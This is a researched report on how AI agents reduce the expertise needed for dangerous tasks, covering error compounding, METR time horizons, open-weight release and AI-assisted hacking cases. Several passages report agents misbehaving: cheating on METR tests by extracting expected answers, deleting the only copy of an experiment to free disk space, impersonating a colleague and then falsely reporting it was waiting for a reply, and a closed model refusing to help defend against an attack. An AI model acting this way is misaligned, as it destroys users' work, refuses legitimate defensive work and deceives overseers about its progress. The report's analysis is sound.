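# Remaining bottlenecks when dangerous tasks are delegated to AI agents

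## What users hand to AI agents and what remains for them to do

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a goal, acts through software tools over many steps, and reacts to the results. The model is usually the same kind that runs a chatbot, but the software around it lets it run commands on a computer, open web pages, edit files and keep notes on what it has already tried. Earlier worries about language models centred on harmful or inaccurate text, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents. An agent with the right tools can also send emails, execute code and modify databases, and some of those actions are irreversible.

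This matters for dangerous tasks because many of them used to be out of reach for most people, who lacked the skill. If an agent supplies the skill, any remaining limit has to come from something else.

### Advice and delegation

Delegating a task to an AI agent means having the agent carry it out, whereas a chatbot that gives advice leaves the work to the user. Suppose someone wants to put a small club's website online but has never run a web server, the program that sends pages to visitors' browsers. A chatbot can explain every step, but the user still has to follow the explanation, type the commands, notice unexpected responses, and describe problems well enough to get useful help. If an agent has access to the machine, the user only has to provide the request and the pages. The agent installs the software, reads the error messages and tries again.

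| Part of the job | With a chatbot's advice | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the site is for | User | User |
| Paying for a machine and a web address | User | User, unless the agent has a means of payment |
| Installing and configuring the software | User, following instructions | Agent |
| Dealing with error messages | User, with the chatbot's help | Agent |
| Checking that the pages load | User | Agent, and the user can look too |
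| Noticing that the server is insecure or has no backups | User, if they know to look | Agent, if it checks; otherwise perhaps nobody |

The item in the last row is hard for users to check, because a badly secured server looks the same as a well secured one until somebody breaks in, whereas anyone can notice a page that fails to load.

Such jobs are now common. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of those about how to do it.

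In practice, there is no sharp line between advice and delegation. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, lists instruction, troubleshooting, tool selection and autonomous tool use as ways AI can reduce the expertise a person needs. But a person who receives instructions is still limited by their own ability to carry them out, while a person who delegates is limited by the agent's ability instead, at least for the steps that happen in software.

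A novice is a person without training or experience in the task at hand, whatever their other skills. Anthropic's researchers also rated expertise task by task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner at Rust. Novices in studies usually have some relevant knowledge. For example, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and half from biological fields.

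Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. Novices can already do a fair amount with a search engine and instructional videos, so the comparison has to include them. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the comparison group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube but not AI models. The term also reflects an older view of how AI helps people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes useful systems as raising a user to a higher level of knowledge or skill. But a user who delegates a task to an agent, such as setting up a server, may get it done and learn nothing. A test of what users learned would then miss most of the effect, so researchers have to measure what got done.

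Tacit knowledge is know-how gained by practice that is hard to put into written instructions. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching others and then failing repeatedly under supervision. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, describes a historical case. When the Soviet Union moved production of its anthrax weapon to a new plant, the staff there had extensive protocols and samples but still took five years to achieve production. They closed the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the institute that had designed the weapon came to work beside them.

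### Four barriers

Agents have a small chance of making a mistake at each step of a task, so they are less likely to finish longer tasks, a problem known as error compounding.

A skilled user can catch some of those mistakes and steer the agent back. A novice may not notice them, or may notice them but not know what to ask for. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of 31 people working with two agents, found that users trusted the agents prematurely and misunderstood how they worked. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly argues that people without a grounding in the field cannot tell whether an AI's laboratory guidance is correct.

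Some tasks need physical materials, equipment, a place to work and a person to do the manual work. An agent can fill in an order form, but the supplier may ask who is buying, and the order still needs a delivery address.

Someone also has to plan the task and choose targets, deciding what to attempt, against whom and for what purpose. A step that succeeds technically may still gain them nothing. Users do most of this planning in ordinary work with agents, but they may do it because they prefer to rather than because the agent would do it badly.

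The club's website barely involves the last two barriers, because it needs no materials beyond a rented machine and the plan fits in a sentence. Dangerous tasks vary widely in how many of the four barriers they involve. Breaking into a computer system may require no physical materials, whereas work with a pathogen involves all four barriers.

### Whether a barrier will last

A barrier is lasting if it stays in place when models improve and become cheaper, and weakening if it shrinks as models improve, attempts get cheaper or automation spreads. Three questions help to distinguish the two.

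Errors over long tasks become less of a barrier as models improve. The evaluation group METR (2026) measures the length of a software task by the time a skilled person would need for it, and found that the length agents can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Better models do not obviously reduce the need for a person in the laboratory, unless the laboratory itself becomes automated.

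A barrier can shrink as attempts get cheaper, even if the agent gets no better. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 one hacker set agents on more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies for some $5,000 in model fees. That is roughly $50 for each success and $4 for each site attempted. More than nine in ten attempts failed, but at $4 a try the failures hardly matter. This reasoning applies only to tasks where a failure wastes little time or money and success is easy to recognise. A failed laboratory experiment can use up weeks of work and materials, and the person running it may not know why it failed.

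Some bottlenecks depend on rules that someone must enforce. For example, DNA suppliers can check what customers order and who is ordering, a practice known as synthesis screening. A model's improvement at writing code does not in itself weaken this check. But the check exists only as long as suppliers carry it out, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that screening methods have to keep adapting as AI-assisted design changes. Governments and companies can deliberately strengthen barriers of this kind, unlike those that exist only because agents make mistakes.

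The answers can differ. For example, a user's inability to find faults might matter less as agents get better at checking their own work, but easy retries would not help if every attempt contains a fault the user cannot see.

### What public agents can do

As of December 2026, AI agents that anyone can buy or download can write and repair software, configure servers, analyse data and work for hours without human intervention. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reported in November that hackers were using widely available AI tools to breach corporate networks within hours. In a more advanced case, Anthropic describes its Claude model working largely autonomously for 11 days to write a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum wrote in July that agents could already handle the initial selection and operation of specialised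 software tools, and it expected them to coordinate several advanced tools across a whole workflow in the near future.

### Computer tasks and physical tasks

An agent can carry out tasks on a computer directly. It issues a command, gets a result within seconds and can then try something else, usually using up only the model's running time. In a wet lab, where people work hands-on with biological or chemical materials, the agent mostly produces text that a person has to act on, so it is back to giving advice.

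Some computer tasks have been delegated almost completely. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the hacker with the 1,200 targets "did almost none of the work". Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who found the operation, took it as proof that commercially available agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish. For physical tasks, the best public evidence points against this kind of delegation. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the novices with AI models completed the core series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference well within chance.

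The two results are less directly opposed than they look. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, which were well behind those on sale at the end of 2026. Their participants asked the models for advice and did the bench work themselves, whereas the hacker delegated work to the AI. Because the cases differ in the age of the models and how people used them as well as in setting, the contrast should not be attributed entirely to the difficulty of laboratory work.

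Biological research includes a good deal of computing, so the division of work between agents and users doesn't neatly follow the boundaries between fields. Specialised design software normally takes expertise to operate, but the research organisation RAND has warned that agents may weaken that requirement for people with limited knowledge of the field. An agent could therefore remove the need for expertise at one stage of a project but not at the next. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments to order on automated equipment, might eventually allow some of the bench work to be done through software as well.

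### Why it bears on releasing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access. They can then train the model to refuse certain requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Others publish the weights for download. In a July 2026 statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic argued that models with published weights potentially carry a higher risk, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

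People have long defended publishing technical information by arguing that a text does little by itself, but this defence is weaker when what is published is a capable AI agent. To use a scientific paper, a reader must understand it and have the necessary practical skill, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history shows how much skill that can take. A downloaded model can carry out the steps for its user. This weakens the defence most for computer tasks, since in a wet lab the user still faces much of the practical difficulty that a reader of the paper would.

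Refusals and monitoring are barriers that the developer has to enforce, and it has little means of doing so on a downloaded copy. Decisions about release therefore depend heavily on barriers outside the model. Those barriers have to hold for as long as copies circulate, and in that time other people may modify the model or connect it to better tools. Downloadable models can also be capable. Quartz (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, approached the performance of the leading American systems at lower cost.

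None of this settles whether a given model's weights should stay private. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, opposes a ban, and wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Defenders use open models too, and a policy that counts only what attackers gain will misjudge cases where defenders need them. Forlini reports that when an autonomous agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a closed model refused to help with the defence and the company turned to an open one.

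### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can calculate an agent's chance of finishing a whole task from its error rate per step, but they have to make assumptions about whether errors are independent and whether the agent corrects them. Tests of agents replace these assumptions with measurements, but usually involve well-defined tasks with clear scoring and no novice directing the agent.

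Usage records show how large numbers of people actually use AI, but they come mostly from legitimate users and don't show what happened after the session. Anthropic's researchers, for example, could not tell whether anyone went on to use the code. Randomised trials with people are the best way to isolate what the AI adds, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models.

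Case reports prove that something can happen outside a test, but they are poor guides to how often it does, because novices who fail rarely make the news and careful attackers may never be discovered. Fagerland found his hackers because they had left their own systems exposed on the internet. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) likewise describes an intruder who breached 14 companies, using agents to do the legwork, and left large holes in his own work. It is hard to tell from such cases whether low-skilled attackers are usually careless or whether researchers see only the careless ones.

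Studies of supply controls test whether a rule works in practice, such as whether suppliers stop the orders they should. Their results hold only while the suppliers' practice stays the same. Expert judgement covers the rest, including outcomes that no one could ethically test. But an expert's forecast depends on what they believe current models can do, and that belief may be a year out of date.

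## How errors build up over a long task

Suppose an agent has to move a club's old newsletters onto its new website. It opens each file, copies the text, repairs the layout and adds a link to an index page. Each step is easy, but decades of newsletters require hundreds of them. Even if the agent almost never makes a mistake on a single page, it may still be unlikely to finish the whole archive without making one.

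### The compounding formula

The chance is easy to calculate under some strong assumptions. Say that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that a mistake at one step leaves the chances at the others unchanged, and that nobody repairs anything, so one error fails the whole job. A task of H steps then succeeds only if all H steps do, which has probability

p × p × ... × p = p^H

To find how long a task the agent can finish at a chosen success rate s, set p^H equal to s and take natural logarithms of both sides. This gives H ln p = ln s, and therefore

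H = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and one that gets 99.9% right has about the same chance of completing a 693-step task.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 | 37% |
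| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 | 99% |

Once errors are rare, cutting the error rate tenfold lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Requiring 99% success instead of 50% divides that length by about 69, whatever the agent's accuracy. An agent that finishes long tasks half the time may therefore be reliable only on very short ones.

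Steps are hard to count in real work, where one command may do as much as twenty others. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) instead measures a task's length as METR does, by the time a skilled person would need, and assumes a constant chance of failure in each minute of that time. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its half-life is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early results about as well as the more complicated one METR had used.

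### Catching and fixing errors

If the agent, other software or the user catches and fixes a share d of the errors, the rate of uncorrected errors per step falls from 1 - p to (1 - p)(1 - d). For an agent that makes an error on 1% of steps, fixing nine in ten errors lowers this rate to 0.1%, and the longest task it can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. Cutting the agent's own error rate to a tenth would have the same effect.

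How much errors compound therefore depends on who can notice them. A novice who can't adds nothing to d, so the length of job the agent can complete depends on what it and its tools catch by themselves.

Agents seem to catch few of their own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the error. Recovery per run is not quite the same as d, but using it as a rough substitute would extend 69 steps only to about 99.

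The task environment made a large difference. In software repair, the agents' own reasoning missed the error in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests exposed mistakes and passing tests confirmed the fixes. Agents operating computers usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated survival world, found a similar pattern. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after much trial and error, and they did worse when no error message prompted them to act.

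Agents can notice an error without fixing it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed it. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. These figures come without a human check of the annotations, and they cover only failed runs, so they leave out errors that agents caught in successful ones. They do suggest that d should count only errors that somebody both notices and undoes.

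Some errors can't be undone. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved.

### Trying again

A user can also start over when an attempt fails. If each attempt works with probability q and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 - (1 - q)^n. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and about a 99% chance in 100.

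As with the attacks on websites, this favours people who can keep trying after a failure. Someone with the time or materials for only three attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. To have an even chance, they would need a method that works about 21% of the time. A failed attempt can also make the next one harder, for instance by alerting somebody.

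Repetition also works only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded, and checks along the way help much more than a check at the end. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent would complete a 1,000-step job without error about once in 23,000 attempts. With a reliable test after every ten steps, an agent that repeats only the failed blocks would finish in about 1,100 steps on average. Such tests are often available in programming, which is one reason agents do well at it. The same reasoning transfers poorly to work in which a fault shows up only at the end.

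The assumption that attempts are independent may also be wrong. An agent with a 5% average success rate might have a 5% chance of succeeding at every task, or it might always succeed at one task in twenty and never at the rest. At least one of a hundred attempts at a given task would almost certainly succeed in the first case, but in the second, all hundred would fail on 95% of tasks.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks in everyday and professional software, three times per task. All three runs failed in 65% of model-task pairs, all three succeeded in 12.5%, and results were mixed in only 22.5%. If every pair had shared the overall success rate of about 24%, more than half would have had mixed results. However, three runs are too few to distinguish an impossible task from an unlikely one, since a task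 with a 5% chance of success would still fail three times in a row 86% of the time. Some of the models that failed a task three times might have succeeded at least once in a hundred attempts.

This kind of variation matters less to someone who doesn't care which attempt succeeds. The hacker who set agents on more than 1,200 websites needed them to succeed on only some of the sites. Someone who needs one particular task done can't switch to another, and if their request contains a mistake, every new attempt is likely to repeat it.

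### An experiment with long, simple tasks

The compounding formula assumes constant accuracy per step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accuracy stays constant on long but easy tasks.

"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" first states, as a proposition, a formula for how the length of task an agent can finish depends on its accuracy at each step. Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the length an agent can finish half the time, whereas raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds 69. Each doubling of length also takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before. Going from 8 steps to 16 requires raising accuracy from 91.7% to 95.8%, but going from 64 to 128 requires raising it only from 98.9% to 99.5%. On a test of single steps, the later improvement would look negligible, which is the illusion in the title. Compounding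 errors could therefore quickly become less of an obstacle for unskilled people while scores on short tests barely change.

The experiment separates carrying out a plan from making one, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between -99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

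The main tests used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. At a steady 99% accuracy, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so the model's average accuracy must have been closer to 95%. Larger models lasted considerably longer, although the task required none of the extra knowledge they usually have. When looking up numbers and adding them were tested separately, the models did both almost perfectly over many turns, but they struggled to keep track of the total at the same time.

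Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Length alone could explain this, since models tend to do worse with more text to take into account. Or a model's earlier mistakes could make new ones more likely, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. To tell these explanations apart, they edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

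Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect with that history. But as the researchers inserted more errors into the history, accuracy fell further, including for the very large models. This is likely because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them.

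Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. With this ability switched on, Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest that training on whether the answer is right may make models less likely to continue a pattern. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to earlier answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering its accuracy.

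Other remedies were less successful. When the researchers told models to recheck their previous totals, some improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and others made mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly. Showing the model just its most recent turns worked well, but only because the latest total contains everything the next step needs, which is rarely true of real projects.

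Reasoning also let models do more in one go. When given a whole list of words at once and made to answer without reasoning, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Current models are much more capable, so the gap between reasoning and answering directly is now more informative than the totals.

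Adding numbers is very different from running an agent, and Sinha and colleagues describe success at their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also read through annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, but they did not test this in a controlled experiment.

The 2026 data from Rahman and colleagues suggest that reasoning has not removed the broader problem of errors following errors. In software repair, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning may explain part of this difference. But an agent that has deleted a needed file will also keep failing however clearly it reasons, and some parts of a task are harder than others.

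### Runs that go well or derail

When errors cluster, more runs finish without any, but the runs that go wrong contain more of them than they would if the same overall error rate came from independent errors. Suppose the software-repair rates hold throughout a run and each step depends only on the one before. About 4.8% of all steps will then be wrong. An agent would get through 20 steps without an error in about 54% of runs, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

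Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reach a similar view in *The Horizon Gap*, based on a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks. They call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", meaning a baseline for measuring departures. They think the evidence points towards runs that either go fine or derail badly, for reasons researchers cannot yet reliably predict. They found no general theory that accounts for this.

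The main example is *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread its situation, for instance by believing that an order had already arrived, and then got stuck in loops or gave up. These breakdowns did not coincide with the model's memory filling up. The models tested are now old, and scores from the later *Vending-Bench 2* would not easily show whether the pattern persists. According to Epoch AI's page on that version, the headline score averages five simulated years per model, so five mediocre years can produce the same average as four good years and one disastrous one.

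In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) looked for sudden breakdowns in 23,392 runs by ten open models by measuring how disorderly an agent's choice of tools became. They detected breakdowns in up to 19% of a model's runs. The strongest models had the highest rates, which the researchers attribute to those models' more ambitious strategies.

Not every failure is sudden, though. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task and found no clear difference in tool choice during the first half. After that, the failed runs drifted away from the tools that successful runs tend to use, and each unusual choice raised the chance of another by about 23 percentage points. Classifying runs as either fine or derailed may therefore describe their outcomes better than their progress.

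Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Ord had assumed that the risk stays constant, but he dropped that assumption in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data suggested that the risk declines. If so, agents would do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. The two curves that fit the data best differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

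Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the apparent decline in risk per step could come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk per step and half carry 10%. Average success is 63% at 10 steps. If every task carried the same constant risk, average success would fall to 10% at 50 steps. The actual average is 31% because many of the easy tasks still succeed, even though the risk within each task never changes. Zhao therefore analyzed repeated runs of the same task and found no evidence of a decline. For five leading models in the older of two METR datasets, the results suggested a rising risk, but only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

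If many runs go wrong early enough for someone to notice, restarting them could replace some of the skill needed to repair them. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. But that estimate relies on knowing which tools successful runs use. A novice would have to judge a run by whether its steps looked correct, and the last step looked correct in 84% of the failed software and computer runs that Rahman and colleagues examined.

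## How long agents can work alone before they fail

The compounding formula uses an agent's error rate per step to calculate the length of task it can finish. Nobody knows that error rate for real work, so METR measures the length directly. It gives agents software tasks of very different lengths and looks for the length at which they start to fail.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the average. Where METR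 has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success P from the time t that a person needs. One way to write it is

ln(P / (1 - P)) = β (ln h - ln t)

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and P is 50%. Setting P to 80% makes the left-hand side ln 4, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β). The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on β.

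A time horizon describes how hard a task is. It is a poor guide to how long the agent runs, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a short task doesn't make it a long one. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them. By that standard, moving a club's newsletters onto its website is a short task, however many pages it involves. A long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

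An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The figures for 2026

At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person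 about a working week.

Growth has also sped up. In January METR estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) from 2023 onwards, compared with about seven months for the longer trend. Faisal gives roughly 3.6 months for the November update. At that rate task lengths grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold if they double every seven months.

The horizon is much shorter when a task must be done reliably. In early 2026 the best 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of the best 50% horizon. Ord's half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure per minute, predicts nearly four hours, so agents fail at fairly short tasks more often than the model implies. METR describes the trends in the two horizons as very similar, which suggests that the ratio between them has not changed much. If that ratio continues to hold, an agent that finishes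 week-long tasks half the time would finish half-day tasks 80% of the time.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extrapolating from horizons at lower success rates is no substitute, because the result depends heavily on the model used. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. The half-life model gives about ten minutes from the same 50% horizon.

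### How far to trust the figures

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's early 2026 suite took people eight hours or more, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models passed almost everything in it. Cotra adds that the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

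METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

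Equal multiples of task length may not mean equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and found that tasks barely get harder for the models as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

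Agents can also pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup (METR, 2026). Cheating means exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden strategy, such as by extracting the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
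|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The problem affects more than one model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Outside a laboratory there may be no reviewers, and a user who can check only whether a test passes may end up with work that passes the test but does nothing else.

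METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained, have clear goals, and produce results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the scoring covered the whole result instead of only what an automatic test could check. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none clearly useful. In another, Newsroom America reports, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

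A tidy task also helps the agent in a less obvious way, because someone who understood the problem has already written the description, decided what counts as success and supplied the files. A novice who delegates a task has to do all that or leave it to the agent.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the charts are badly misleading about real work. He compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal research tasks. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply horizons of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's tasks and 9 minutes on Google's.

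Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, which METR did not make. It puts the best 80% horizon in September 2026 at 26.7 hours. A 50% horizon of one working week, combined with the older ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons, would give about four hours. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible for anyone to complete, an objection Naam discusses. But even four hours is twenty times the figure for OpenAI, so agents probably still do much better on clean tests than in daily work.

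### Losing track and starting wrong

Success rates show that agents fail at long tasks, but not why. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made tasks longer by adding steps that couldn't be skipped or by joining several tasks together, then looked at how the failures changed. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions that could complete it. For example, finding and buying a pair of headphones under a price limit takes at least eight actions. They didn't count the agent's own steps because an agent that fumbles a short task can also take many.

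Agents built on versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 attempted tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and robots in more than 3,100 runs. The number of steps at which they began to fail varied by type of task. An agent controlling a robot might reliably move one block but fail completely when the task required three moves in order, while web agents handled similar numbers of steps.

An AI judge then labelled the failures using seven categories that could overlap. Some failures concerned a single moment, such as a misread instruction or an unnoticed change on the screen. Others, such as forgetting a constraint or building on earlier mistakes, took a longer run to develop. Planning and memory failures increasingly dominated as tasks grew. On the 40 runs that experts also labelled, the judge agreed with them at 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed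 with each other at only 0.61, so the categories are quite open to interpretation, and the exact mix of failures deserves less weight than the shift towards planning and memory.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that larger models alone will not be enough, and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. One such method, presented in *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), has since done well. The paper starts from the observation that an agent usually keeps its instructions, its past actions and its assessment of its own progress in one growing text. Old details become hard to find, and if the agent wrongly records that a part is finished, it bases all its later work on that mistake.

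One system divides the work among three copies of a model. The first keeps a record of the task and assigns the next piece of work, the second carries it out with a fresh memory, and the third checks the result but cannot change it. Work is recorded as done only after the third copy confirms it. Without changing the model, this raised the share of tasks passed from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a test that mixes desktop and command-line work, and from 2.8% to 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0, a harder test of desktop work. Losing track of a task is therefore partly a fault in the software around the model. Someone can reduce it without training anything, and a novice can benefit from the improvement without understanding it.

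An early mistake is harder to deal with, because a careful record will preserve it. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through and took a median of another 67% of the run to show in the outcome. Most of these faults lay in the agent's understanding of the task, where it had either made a wrong decision or made something up and then treated it as known. People had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of those an AI annotator traced the trouble to an earlier step.

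The runs were short, with medians of 33 steps for one agent system and 9 for another group. If the same proportions held for a ten-hour job, a typical early mistake would stay hidden for more than six hours, and a user who checked halfway through would see the agent working steadily on the wrong thing.

In one run at a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done.

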